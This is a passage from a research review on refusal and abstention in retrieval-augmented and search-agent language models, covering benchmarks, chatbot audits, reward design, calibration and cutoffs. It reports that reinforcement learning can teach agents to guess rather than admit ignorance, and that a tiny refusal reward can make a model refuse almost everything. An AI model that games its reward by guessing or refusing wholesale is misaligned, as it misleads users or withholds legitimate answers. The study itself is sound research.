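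Tool outputs may also influence models more than retrieved passages do. When Varlamov and colleagues presented the same wrong value as a retrieved passage instead of a tool output, Llama-3.1-8B repeated it 11 points less often and Qwen2.5-7B 35 points less often. The other three models in that comparison showed no clear change.

The 70B model was only slightly better at keeping right answers and was worse at refusing after a tool failure. We can't infer the general effect of size from this one model, which is from a different generation and was run in compressed form. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) found no significant link between correct refusals and size or release date across 27 models, but they tested only cases where evidence was missing.

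There is less evidence on frontier models. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites an experiment in which GPT-5.2 was 89.2% accurate on tasks that called for its own knowledge, but only 33.7% accurate when it was also given a highly plausible passage that contradicted that knowledge. These figures don't separate wrong answers from refusals, so they don't show whether GPT-5.2 would repeat GRAB-RAG's pattern.

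### When the passages disagree with each other

If one passage gives 1908 and another gives 1921, a model can detect the conflict even if it has no other information about the library. Such conflicts seem common. Setiawan cites an estimate that about 25% of contexts retrieved from the web contain conflicting information.

When passages conflicted, older models tended to keep the answer they gave without any passages. In tests by Xie and colleagues, GPT-4 kept this closed-book answer in 65.4% of cases when one passage supported it and another contradicted it. The order of the passages also mattered, though it was irrelevant to the question. Llama 2 7B kept its answer in 33.3% of cases when the supporting passage came first and in 82.8% when the contradicting one did.

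The models seldom declined to choose an answer. ChatGPT selected "Uncertain" for 72–84% of questions when given only irrelevant passages, but for only 2–4% when the prompt also contained one passage for each answer. As in GRAB-RAG, the model often abstained when no passage offered an answer, but did so much less when the passages offered a doubtful one.

In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with matched sets of five documents. One set contained the answer, another lacked it, and a third contained two different answers. The researchers replaced the real answers with invented ones so that the models couldn't rely on memory. The prompts told the models to answer, refuse or report a conflict. The table gives the percentage of cases each model classified correctly, averaged over four prompts.

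| Model | Answer present | Answer missing | Answers conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 66 | 94 | 58 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 41 | 97 | 44 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73 | 66 | 76 |

Two of the three models detected missing evidence far more reliably than conflicting evidence, but Qwen3-4B did slightly better on conflicts. OLMo's 97% is less impressive given that the model handled only 41% of the answerable cases correctly. Huq and colleagues also report that larger models tended to refuse too much. Most of the 16 models they tested scored near chance when prompted. But a simple classifier trained on the internal states of the three models in the table detected 84–94% of the conflicts, so those states contained evidence of many conflicts that the models didn't report.

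Researchers disagree about whether a model should refuse in such cases. RefusalBench requires a refusal when passages contradict each other, except in its mildest cases. The labelling rules in *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) state that "Disagreement alone is NOT a reason to abstain". If any document supports an answer, they call for one that acknowledges the conflict. A reply that one source dates the library to 1908 and another to 1921 would fail on RefusalBench but probably pass under these rules.

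The second rule is better for most readers, who learn more from two dates and their sources than from "I don't know". A refusal makes more sense when another program needs a single value and can't use an explanation. Sometimes the model can resolve the conflict, for instance when one page is older. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), though, cites work in which larger models could say that a fact might have changed but failed to reflect this in their answers.

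RefusalBench includes frontier models, but its headline scores don't separate contradictions from other defects. Claude Sonnet 4, the best model on single documents, had a refusal accuracy of only 36.1% on multiple documents. Some of the failures may be refusals that gave the wrong reason, because Muhamed and colleagues found that models often used "missing information" as a catch-all. A model that does this avoids repeating a doubtful claim but wrongly tells the user that the passages contain no answer. To detect this, an experimenter needs to record whether each reply mentions the conflict, as well as whether it is right, wrong or a refusal.

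## When the model runs its own searches

In the experiments described so far, someone else chose the passages. Many current systems let the model decide whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. Such a system, often called a search agent, writes a query, reads the top few results, and then searches again, answers or refuses.

When the model writes its own queries, the passages it gets depend on its wording. A poor query can miss an answer that is in the collection, and a query that assumes too much can return text that seems to confirm the assumption. After a failed search, the model can search again instead of having to answer or refuse. This helps if the collection contains the fact, but if nobody knows the fact or the question is unclear, another search mostly adds text that looks like an answer.

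### Testing questions that no search can answer

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, compared nine models with and without a search tool. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and range from small ones such as Llama-3.2-3B to OpenAI's o4-mini and Qwen3-235B. With the tool, each model could search a 2025 copy of Wikipedia up to ten times per question, and each search returned three passages.

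Half of the 1,188 test questions have no direct answer. These 594 questions are of three types:

- **Answer unknown** (146 questions), such as who won the 2030 football World Cup;
- **False premise** (192), such as how many eggs tigers lay;
- **Underspecified** (256), such as the capital of Georgia, which could be the country or the American state.

Xie and colleagues took these unanswerable questions from existing datasets and removed by hand any that a search could now answer, such as one about the death of a television character who was still alive when the question was written. They then looked for answerable questions of similar meaning and length, so that neither feature would reveal which questions were unanswerable. One of the answerable questions is about the capital of "the country of Georgia".

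They measured accuracy on the answerable half of the questions and the share of correct refusals on the unanswerable half. They defined refusal broadly, to include correcting a false premise, asking for clarification and covering several readings of the question. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses, and it agreed with a human annotator on only 84 of 100 responses to unanswerable questions.

### How much search reduced correct refusals

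Xie and colleagues report that search raised answer accuracy by 24.0% and lowered refusal accuracy by 12.8%. Both are relative changes. Answer accuracy went from 55.5% to 68.8%, a gain of 13.3 points, and correct refusals went from 54.7% to 47.7%, a loss of 7.0 points. (The 54.7% looks slightly too high. The nine models' own figures average 53.6%, which would make the loss 5.9 points.)

Most of that loss comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost 2.5 points on average, and Kimi-K2 gained half a point. The table gives averages in percent, first without search and then with it.

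| Question type | Right answers, nine models | Correct refusals, nine models | Correct refusals, without Hermes3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 40.7 → 60.2 | 65.0 → 60.4 | 63.1 → 63.5 |
| False premise | 50.8 → 65.3 | 69.6 → 60.7 | 67.8 → 64.1 |
| Underspecified | 73.8 → 80.6 | 27.7 → 22.0 | 27.1 → 23.2 |

Xie and colleagues report that search did the most harm on underspecified questions, which is true in relative terms, since the share of these questions that the models caught fell by about a fifth. In percentage points, the drop was larger for false-premise questions. Without Hermes, the drop was about four points for both types, and there was no drop for questions with unknown answers. It is arguably more worrying that the models caught only 28% of the underspecified questions even without search.

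If a right answer and a correct refusal count equally, search helps overall as long as fewer than about two-thirds of the questions are unanswerable, which is surely true of ordinary use. A high penalty for wrong answers could change that, but we can't tell from the published figures whether it would, because they don't separate refusals from wrong answers among the answerable questions that the model didn't get right.

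### How partial matches replace a refusal

Suppose Ostrey has a college library, which opened in 1934, as well as its public library. Someone asks, "When did the Ostrey library open?" Without search, a careful model would ask which library they mean. In this invented example, a model with search does the following.

1. It searches for "Ostrey library opening date". The results describe the public library's architect and the college library's new roof, but give no opening date. They do show that there are two libraries, which is a good reason to stop and ask.
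2. The model treats the missing date as the problem and searches for "Ostrey Public Library opened". It has now chosen a library without telling the user. The results say that builders laid the foundation stone in 1906.
3. It searches for "Ostrey Public Library opening ceremony" and finds a page that gives 1908.
4. It answers "1908" and cites the page.

Every passage is true, and the last one is sufficient context for the model's rewritten question but not for the question the user asked. The college library no longer appears in the results, so someone who checked only the final passage would find nothing wrong.

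Some real cases end similarly. Xie and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-3B, "Who was playing when the shooting started?" Without search, it responded by asking which shooting they meant. After one search, it named the band on stage at an Ohio nightclub in 2004. Qwen3-235B was asked who won rookie of the year at the 2021 MAMA awards for Asian pop music. Without search, it answered that the awards have no such official prize, but after four searches it named a basketball player.

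One of the failures Xie and colleagues describe is debatable. GPT-4o-mini was asked how many years "we" had been at war, and it made two searches and listed several current wars. Xie and colleagues present this as a failure to ask which war the user meant, but their grading instructions accept an answer that covers several interpretations of the question.

### What the searches bring back

Documents seldom say that something is unknown. GPT-4o-mini judged that only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions gave a reason to refuse. The models refused 89–99% of the time when all the retrieved documents gave such a reason, and 16–20% of the time when none did.

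This contrast doesn't show that the documents caused the refusals, because a well-known false premise is easy to reject and a search is more likely to find a page correcting it. Xie and colleagues ran a better test by adding ten invented documents for each question that explained why the information was unavailable. Correct refusals rose by only 3.6 points on average. The documents may have ranked too low for the models to see them often, so reading them could have a larger effect.

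The choice of collection affected refusals less than the paper's emphasis on noisy retrieval suggests. Across six models, the rate of correct refusals was 50.2% with the 2025 Wikipedia, 47.9% with a 2018 copy, and 50.1% with a noisy web collection that excluded Wikipedia. Live web search gave the fewest correct refusals (46.5%) and the most correct answers (72.3%). The noisy collection mainly raised the cost, to 3.6 times that of the 2025 Wikipedia.

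### What extra searching costs

Xie and colleagues measure cost as "tokens per correctness". Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write. If a response uses $g$ generated tokens, $x$ input tokens and $s$ searches, then

$$\text{TPC} = \frac{\sum (g + 0.25x + 500s)}{\text{number of right answers and correct refusals}},$$

where the sum covers all the questions. The weights follow typical prices in 2025. A response with 200 generated tokens, 1,200 input tokens and two searches costs 1,500, and if half of such responses are correct, the score is 3,000.

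Search doubled the average score, from 382 to 765. Every search adds 500 to the score, even a worthwhile one, so the doubling alone is weak evidence of waste. A test that varied the number of searches allowed is more informative. With o4-mini's built-in search tool, overall accuracy (the average of the two measures) rose from 57.4% with no search to 60.9% with a limit of three. Raising the limit to 19 did not improve accuracy further, but nearly doubled the cost again. Correct refusals fell from 52.3% with no search to 46.3% at the highest limit.

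More reasoning also helped very little. Moving o4-mini from low to high reasoning effort raised answer accuracy from 74.1% to 74.6% and lowered correct refusals from 46.6% to 45.4%. Both changes are small enough to be chance, but the cost almost tripled. GPT-4o-mini became less likely to refuse an unanswerable question if it had received a series of answerable ones earlier in the conversation, while a series of unanswerable ones left its refusal rate about the same.

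### Prompts that restore refusals

Four changes that needed no training gave these averages over six models with search.

| Change | Right answers | Correct refusals | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Warn that the question may be unanswerable | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| The same warning with five worked examples | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Judge first whether the question is answerable | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
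| Add the invented documents to the collection | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

The warning alone raised correct refusals by 10 points, more than search had taken away, and lowered answer accuracy by 1.5 points. It also made the system cheaper to run. The models could evidently identify many of these questions as unanswerable but didn't refuse them until prompted. However, Xie and colleagues tested the prompts only with search on, so the same wording might raise refusals just as much without search, leaving the gap between the two settings unchanged.

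### Chatbots before and after web search

Audits of public chatbots seem to show a much larger effect. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims in the news. According to its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten chatbots left 31% of its prompts unanswered in August 2024 but answered every prompt in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of responses repeating a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard attributes both changes to the adoption of web search.

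NewsGuard's monthly reports divide responses into false claims, non-responses and debunks. If the annual figures use the same categories, debunks also rose, from 51% to 65%. About 45% of the lost refusals would then have become correct responses, just short of the 50% needed to break even at the usual penalty. The truthfulness score would have fallen from 33 to 30, a much smaller decline than the headline suggests.

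Even that decline may have little to do with search. NewsGuard didn't test the same chatbots with search turned off, and the claims and the underlying models changed over the year. In NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), eleven chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time and declined to answer 5% of the time. The rate of repeating false claims rose to 35% a month later, too quickly for the adoption of web search to explain it. NewsGuard (2025) had attributed June's 40% failure rate, which includes non-responses, partly to breaking news for which reliable reports were scarce.

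Search access alone doesn't explain the results for individual chatbots either. Euronews (2025) reports that Perplexity's rate of false claims rose from zero to 46%, although it had searched the web from the start. Mistral's rate stayed the same, at 36.67% according to The Decoder. That equals 11 out of 30, so each chatbot's score is probably based on about 30 prompts. By January 2026, the rate across eleven chatbots was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

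*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which NPR and NewsGuard asked six web-connected chatbots 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the stories, and failed to challenge a story less often than the first page of an ordinary search engine did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the plain links. The test didn't include the same chatbots offline, and NPR's categories don't count refusals separately.

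For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered ordinary news questions in 14 languages. They found a significant problem in 45% of responses, most often with sourcing (31%). According to The Sofia Globe, 20% had major accuracy problems. These figures aren't comparable with NewsGuard's, since a true statement with a misleading citation counts as a problem here.

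The BBC's results also improved, while NewsGuard's worsened. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the share of responses to the BBC's questions with significant problems fell from 51% in a February 2025 study to 37% in the later one. NewsGuard and the broadcasters also judge refusals differently. NewsGuard presents declining to answer as an early safeguard that the chatbots later lost, while a companion guide by the EBU and BBC lists refusing legitimate news questions as a fault. Each view fits the questions used, because NewsGuard asks about false claims and the broadcasters ask about news that a chatbot should be able to report.

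### Training that removes refusals

Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. If only correct answers earn points, this training rewards guessing, as accuracy-only benchmarks do.

*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B with ReSearch, an agent made from it by this kind of training. Both models were told to say "I don't know" if they couldn't solve a question. Refusals fell from 18.75% to 3.65%, or from 15 to three of the 80 questions. Right answers rose from 33 to 41 and wrong ones from 32 to 36, so the truthfulness score improved by five points. The agent did become less willing to admit ignorance, as Liu and colleagues say, but on this small test it was still the better system unless wrong answers are penalized more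 than twice as heavily as right ones are rewarded.

The loss matters more when the evidence is missing. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) deleted the passages that gave the answer and tested the same base model. It refused 47% of these questions before training and 3–14% after 100 training steps.

Rewarding a model even slightly for refusing can make it refuse almost every question. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for a refusal. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B this way without first showing it examples of good searches, it refused 99.9% of questions.

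Yang and colleagues provide a likely explanation. The usual training method scores each attempt in a group by taking its reward, subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts are wrong and earn 0, and four are refusals and earn 0.05. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.025, so refusals score +1 and wrong answers score −1. A refusal reward of 0.5 would give the same scores. Early in training, when few attempts are right, even a tiny reward for refusing can therefore push the model hard towards it.

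### Training agents to refuse selectively

Liu and colleagues reward a refusal only when the model seems unable to answer. The model tries each question eight times, and a refusal earns 0.5 only if no attempt is right. They mostly switch this reward off until accuracy stops improving, so that the model learns to search before it learns to refuse. They also withhold it when the attempts give many different answers, which they take as a sign that the model is still exploring.

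Compared with training for correctness alone, this cut wrong answers from about 48% to 36% on average over four datasets, and lowered accuracy by only about one point. The agent trained only for correctness failed about 77% of the refused questions, compared with about half of all questions, so the refusals were clearly better than random. Still, that agent could answer nearly a quarter of the refused questions.

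Zhang and colleagues instead set a separate refusal reward for each question. They first estimate the chance $p$ that the agent will answer correctly, and then set the reward at

$$1 - p^{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. Answering earns $p$ on average, so refusing pays when $1-p^{\gamma} > p$. With $\gamma = 1$ this means a chance below 50%, and with $\gamma = 0.2$ a chance below about 25%. A further adjustment lowers the reward whenever the model refuses more than expected. The table shows results for agents that had first learned from examples of good searches.

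| Refusal reward | Right | Wrong | Refused | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 11.6 |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 14.1% | 42.1% | 29.7 |
| Adjusted, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 25.0 |
| Adjusted, $\gamma = 1$ | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% | 29.9 |

Zhang and colleagues prefer $\gamma = 0.2$, which removes over a third of the wrong answers and lowers accuracy slightly. A fixed reward of 0.6 does as well as their best setting on the usual truthfulness score, although they call fixed rewards a blunt instrument. Their method's advantage is clearer for users who want to keep accuracy high, and for training without example searches, which collapsed under fixed rewards.

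These refusals may not carry over to other conditions. Yang and colleagues tested the agent released by Zhang and colleagues on questions with the evidence deleted, and it refused none of them. Six other released agents refused at most 0.2%. The prompt partly explains these low rates, since Search-R1, one of the six, refused 36.6% once the prompt allowed it to. But it also refused 30.2% with the evidence in place, so deleting the evidence made little difference.

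### Training agents when to search

An agent can also search too little. Yang and colleagues added eight reworded copies of a false claim to the collection and left the true source in place. Search-R1 then made 1.9 searches per question instead of 2.5, and switched to the false claim on about two-thirds of the questions it had answered correctly before. Stopping early was the main problem on these questions. Three models they examined more closely, not including Search-R1, adopted the false claim 25–34% of the time when they found the true source and 70–85% of the time when they didn't.

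Agents need different training to avoid *over-searching* than to avoid stopping too early. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) trains an agent to decide when to search based on its uncertainty. It searches less often than HiPRAG, an earlier agent, when uncertainty is low, but both search often when uncertainty is high. This avoids unnecessary searches, but the agent must still learn what to do when necessary searches fail.

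Yang and colleagues train an agent both to keep searching and to refuse. It first learns from examples of searches that continue past the copies to the original source. Reinforcement learning then gives it 1 point for a right answer backed by that source, 0 for refusing an answerable question and −0.1 for a wrong answer. With eight false copies in the collection, the agent switched to the false claim on 28.9% of the questions it had otherwise answered correctly. The rate was 67.7% for an agent trained on the same questions for correctness alone.

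The gain in refusals is much less impressive. A penalty of 0.1 makes answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being right exceeds 9%, so the agent has little incentive to refuse. It refused 37.6% of questions with the evidence deleted and 27.8% with it intact, a difference of only about ten points. A version based on Llama-3.1-8B distinguished the two cases better, refusing 52.5% and 25.0% respectively, but that result comes from a single training run.

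## Deciding at answer time whether to refuse

People who use a model through a company's interface usually can't retrain it, but they can change its instructions, check its answers against a second source, or withhold answers that look doubtful. All of these make the system refuse more often, and the harm they do depends on how many of the new refusals replace right answers.

### Changing the instructions

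Setiawan ran three small models on the same questions under five policies, three of which differ only in the prompt. The plain prompt tells the model to use only the passages and doesn't mention refusing. The second also tells it to refuse if the passages don't contain enough information. The third tells it to reason step by step about whether the passages contain enough information before deciding whether to refuse. The last two policies add a check against the model's own memory. The table gives the percentage of questions answered, averaged over the three models and two datasets.

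| Policy | Misleading passage | Good passages | Good passages plus two irrelevant ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 58.2 | 91.7 | 91.4 |
| Permission to refuse | 41.6 | 79.3 | 79.0 |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 37.8 | 78.5 | 76.0 |
| Compare with closed-book answer | 13.3 | 33.4 | 32.9 |
| Test passages against closed-book answer | 14.0 | 54.7 | 41.3 |

Permission to refuse lowered the share of questions answered by 16.6 percentage points when the passages were misleading and by 12.4 when they were good. With good passages, 378 answers became refusals, and 205 of those answers had been wrong. At the usual penalty of one point for a wrong answer, permission to refuse therefore raised the score slightly even with good passages. However, Setiawan counted an answer as wrong unless it matched the reference exactly, and only 71 of the 205 shared no words with it. If a more lenient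 grader accepted more than 16 of the other 134, permission to refuse would have lowered the score with good passages.

Asking the model to reason first seems to help a little more, but the whole improvement comes from Phi-4-mini. On Natural Questions, Phi answered 25.7% of the time when given misleading passages, down from 43.1%, while Llama's rate stayed at 74.3%. Phi also began refusing 16.2% of the Natural Questions items it had answered correctly with good passages.

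Setiawan concludes that this kind of reasoning adds little, but the test was weak. The fixed reply format put the decision before the reasoning, so the written reasoning could not affect the decision. Putting the reasoning first would be a fairer test.

### Checking the answer against the model's memory

Both of Setiawan's checks start by asking the model the question again without passages. If the model refuses this time, or reports a confidence below 50 out of 100, the system keeps the answer it gave from the passages. Otherwise, under the first check, the system refuses if the wording of the two answers differs too much. Under the second, it refuses if a separate model judges that any of the passages contradicts the answer given without them.

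These checks reduce answers to misleading passages far more than any prompt does, but the first is hardly selective. Compared with permission to refuse alone, it removed 68% of the answers to misleading passages and 58% of the answers to good ones. Refusing at random would remove the same share of both. The second check is more selective, removing 66% of the answers to misleading passages and 31% of the answers to good ones, though the latter share rises to 48% when two of the five passages are irrelevant.

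The checks did poorly because they compare the passage with the model's closed-book answer, and on the questions used for the misleading test, only 12% of those answers were right. Suppose a model's closed-book answer is that the Ostrey library opened in 1911, when it opened in 1908. A passage with the correct date conflicts with that answer, so the system refuses when it could have answered correctly. If the closed-book answer is instead 1921, the check approves a false passage that also gives the date as 1921.

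Setiawan confirmed this by giving the second check the reference answer instead of the model's memory, though a working system would not have that answer. For Llama on Natural Questions, the change cut the share of right answers lost from 30.5% to 1.1% with good passages. With two irrelevant passages added, the share fell only from 63.9% to 58.3%, perhaps because the checking model treats related text as a contradiction.

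Relaxing the required overlap between the two answers from 0.8 to 0.2 helped somewhat. It raised the share of questions answered with good passages from 33.4% to 46.3%, while the share answered with misleading passages rose only from 13.3% to 16.9%. Moving the confidence cutoff anywhere between 0 and 80 changed no result by more than 0.3 points, because the models that answered closed-book reported an average confidence of 91. Setiawan presents both checks as diagnostic tools and doesn't recommend deploying them.

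### How passages affect confidence scores

A more flexible approach is to give every answer a confidence score and refuse when the score is low. Zhou and colleagues compared several ways to get this score. Verbal confidence is the model's stated estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Agreement is the share of samples that give the most common answer when the model is asked the same question many times. If 12 of 16 samples give the answer 1908, the score is 0.75.

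They measured how well the scores matched the results with the Brier score. If $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, then

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-o_i)^2.$$

Lower Brier scores are better. An answer given with 0.9 confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, and a system that always assigns 0.5 confidence scores 0.25. Zhou and colleagues excluded refusals, so the figures below cover only attempted answers. The English results are for a small Llama model and the Chinese results are for Qwen.

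| Input | English: agreement | English: verbal, one prompt | Chinese: agreement | Chinese: constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 0.127 | 0.445 | 0.250 | 0.242 |
| Ten irrelevant | 0.192 | 0.139 | 0.261 | 0.140 |
| One helpful, nine irrelevant | 0.026 | 0.208 | 0.078 | 0.118 |

On the English questions, irrelevant passages made agreement less reliable, and one helpful passage made it very reliable. Verbal confidence became better calibrated when all the passages were irrelevant, under all four prompts tested. Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that calibration gets worse in that case is therefore true of their agreement-based measures on these questions, but not of verbal confidence.

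The Brier score also depends on how often the model is right. If a share $a$ of its answers are right, assigning confidence $a$ to every answer gives a Brier score of $a(1-a)$, even though it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The last column applies this formula to Qwen's published accuracy, assuming both sets of results come from the same questions. Confidence based on agreement between samples scored better than this constant confidence only when a helpful passage was present. With ten irrelevant passages it scored much worse, because the samples often agreed on a wrong answer.

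A threshold can still work if the scores are all too high, as long as right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) tested this in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, using Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters. The uncertainty measures they tested mostly separated right from wrong answers less well with retrieved passages than without them, unless the passage was chosen to contain the answer.

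They also found that any document lowered the models' average uncertainty, even an irrelevant one. One of their measures roughly counts the different meanings among ten sampled responses. For Mistral on a set of questions about entities, it fell from 4.18 without a document to 1.08 with either an irrelevant document or the right one.

Some of this apparent certainty may come from refusals, since these measures treat ten matching refusals like ten matching answers. Consistent with this, most measures showed Llama's uncertainty rising slightly when it gave the same answer with and without an irrelevant document, so the overall fall must come from questions on which its response changed.

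Soudani and colleagues set out how a good measure should behave when passages arrive:

- If the passage supports an unchanged answer, uncertainty should fall.
- If it contradicts an unchanged answer, uncertainty should rise.
- If the answer changes from wrong to right, uncertainty should fall.
- If it changes from right to wrong, uncertainty should rise.
- If the passage is unrelated and the answer stays the same, uncertainty should stay about the same.

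Existing measures mostly met the first and third conditions, which a measure can do simply by falling whenever text is added. They largely failed the second and fourth, and met the fifth only in some cases. Semantic entropy, for example, measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. With one retriever, Llama's semantic entropy fell from 4.19 to 3.41 on questions where the passages had turned a right answer into a wrong one.

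As a repair, Soudani and colleagues multiply the uncertainty by a factor that depends mainly on whether the passages support the answer. In their best version the factor is

$$1.20 - 0.05\,E - 0.05\,R_1 - 0.90\,R_2,$$

where $E$ measures whether the answers with and without passages agree, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ measure how far the passages support the closed-book answer and the new one. With semantic entropy, this raised the chance that a right answer had lower uncertainty than a wrong one from 67% to 76% on Natural Questions. The gains on two other datasets were 6 and 9 points.

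The repair assumes that the passages are true. If a model that remembers 1908 reads the false passage and switches to 1921, then $E$ and $R_1$ are 0 and $R_2$ is 1, so the factor is 0.30. A true passage that confirms 1908 gives a factor of 0.20, so the system would cut its uncertainty sharply in both cases.

Using the retriever's own scores to decide whether to answer requires no extra calls to the model, but the scores can be misleading. *The Magnitude Mirage* (2026) reports a case in which answering only the 10% of questions with the highest top passage score lowered accuracy from 65.8% to 39.1%. Choosing questions by the gap between the first and twenty-fifth scores instead raised it to 76.8%. This was the most striking case among the retrievers tested, and the difference is usually smaller.

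Huq and colleagues also tested whether their classifiers, which use a model's internal states, could decide when to refuse. When they kept only the 50% of judgements with the highest confidence, accuracy averaged 94.3% across 12 models, compared with 88.8% when they kept 80%. But their documents contained invented answers, and the task may be harder with documents from a real search.

### Combining confidence with sufficiency

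The simplest way to use the sufficiency rater is to refuse whenever it rates the passages insufficient. Joren and colleagues reject this rule because it would discard the many right answers that models give without sufficient passages. Going by their figures for MuSiQue, the rule would lower GPT-4o's accuracy by 34 points and its truthfulness score by at least 12.6 points. Gemma 2 27B was seldom right without sufficient passages, so the rule would lower its accuracy by less than 6 points and might well be worthwhile.

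Joren and colleagues instead use sufficiency as one of two signals. Their method has four steps.

1. Obtain a confidence score $c$. For Gemini and GPT, the prompt asks for the two likeliest answers with a probability for each, and the system keeps the likelier one. For open models, they sample 20 answers and ask the model five times whether each is correct.
2. Run the smaller rater, FLAMe, on the passages. Set $s=1$ if it finds them sufficient and $s=0$ if not.
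3. Use questions with known outcomes to fit a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns the two signals into a probability of error:
$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1c+b_2s)}}.$$
4. Refuse when this probability is above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold gives fewer but more reliable answers.

Suppose the fitted weights are $b_0=2$, $b_1=-4$ and $b_2=-1.5$. An answer with confidence 0.9 and insufficient passages has a 17% chance of being wrong, so the system would probably give it. The rater's judgment matters most when the model is unsure. At confidence 0.4, the chance of error is 60% if the passages are insufficient and 25% if they are sufficient.

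Adding the sufficiency signal raised selective accuracy by up to 2–10% over confidence alone. On HotpotQA, the gain was over 10% for Gemma when the system answered only the questions with the lowest predicted risk of error, and over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 70% coverage. Gemma gained nothing on MuSiQue, where the sufficiency label had no weight in the regression. Joren and colleagues explain that Gemma was right on only 18.4% of those questions, so its low confidence already identified most of the errors.

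The method does not guard against a false but sufficient passage, and may make the problem worse. With the invented weights above, if the model is given 1921 and its reported confidence is 0.9, the estimated chance that it is wrong is 4%.

*SURE-RAG* (2026) uses more detailed evidence, with a separate model judging whether each passage supports, refutes or has no bearing on the proposed answer. The system answers only if the passages as a whole support the answer and a score that penalises disagreement is high enough. This should help when passages give different dates, such as 1908 and 1921, but it can't detect a false passage that no other passage contradicts.

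### Asking first whether the model knows the answer

Zhou and colleagues address the opposite problem, in which irrelevant passages make a model refuse questions it can answer. Their system first measures the model's uncertainty without passages and how much the passages change it. If these measurements suggest that the model's memory or the passages can supply the answer, the system answers. Otherwise, it applies a refusal threshold. The researchers choose all the thresholds by trying many combinations on questions kept for tuning.

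Both the two-stage rule and Setiawan's checks need a closed-book run. When a model is confident that the answer is 1908 and a passage contradicts it, Setiawan's checks make the model refuse, whereas the two-stage rule can keep the model's answer.

The main test used ten irrelevant passages per question. A single threshold on confidence made the untrained model refuse 77.0% of the questions it should have answered, and the two-stage rule reduced this to 28.2%. With no threshold, the same model refused 35.5% of these questions, so most of the reduction only reverses the increase caused by the single threshold. The two-stage rule had a larger advantage over no threshold in the share of questions that ended in a right answer or a correct refusal, which was 29.0% with no threshold, 43.7% with the single threshold and 52.3% with the two-stage rule.

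The exact size of the fall is doubtful. With an over-refusal rate of 28.2% and the reported 10.4% of known questions answered wrongly, the $F_1$ for right answers on the 300 questions described earlier would have to be at least 47%, but the published figure is 24%. The comparison may have used different questions, or one of the figures may be a misprint.

It is also unclear how well the rule would work with ordinary search results. Irrelevant passages lowered uncertainty in the tests by Soudani and colleagues, so a rule based on the change in uncertainty could treat a useless passage as helpful. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) instead trains one classifier to score the model's knowledge and another to score the passages, and the system refuses when both scores are low.

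### Choosing a threshold

Each of these scores needs a cutoff. To choose one, developers usually run the system on a few hundred questions with known answers, sort the answers by score and see what results each cutoff would have produced. The table shows invented results for 500 questions. The last two columns give the truthfulness score with two different penalties for a wrong answer.

| Lowest score accepted | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Selective accuracy | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
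|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30% | 142 | 8 | 95% | 26.8 | 23.6 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 225 | 25 | 90% | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| 0.6 | 70% | 288 | 62 | 82% | 45.2 | 20.4 |
| 0.4 | 86% | 322 | 108 | 75% | 42.8 | −0.4 |
| None | 100% | 335 | 165 | 67% | 34.0 | −32.0 |

The best cutoff is 0.6 if a wrong answer loses one point and 0.8 if it loses three. Lowering the cutoff from 0.8 to 0.6 adds 100 answers, of which 63 are right. With a penalty of three, the break-even chance of being right is 75%, so the added answers lower the total score, even though selective accuracy across all answers at 0.6 is still 82%.

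*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scores a cutoff equivalently, by multiplying its coverage by its selective accuracy minus the break-even chance. Any cutoff with selective accuracy above the break-even chance therefore beats refusing everything, even if a stricter cutoff would do better.

The tuning questions need the same mix of good, irrelevant and misleading passages that users will encounter. Otherwise a low cutoff may look safe in tuning but fail when the search returns bad passages.

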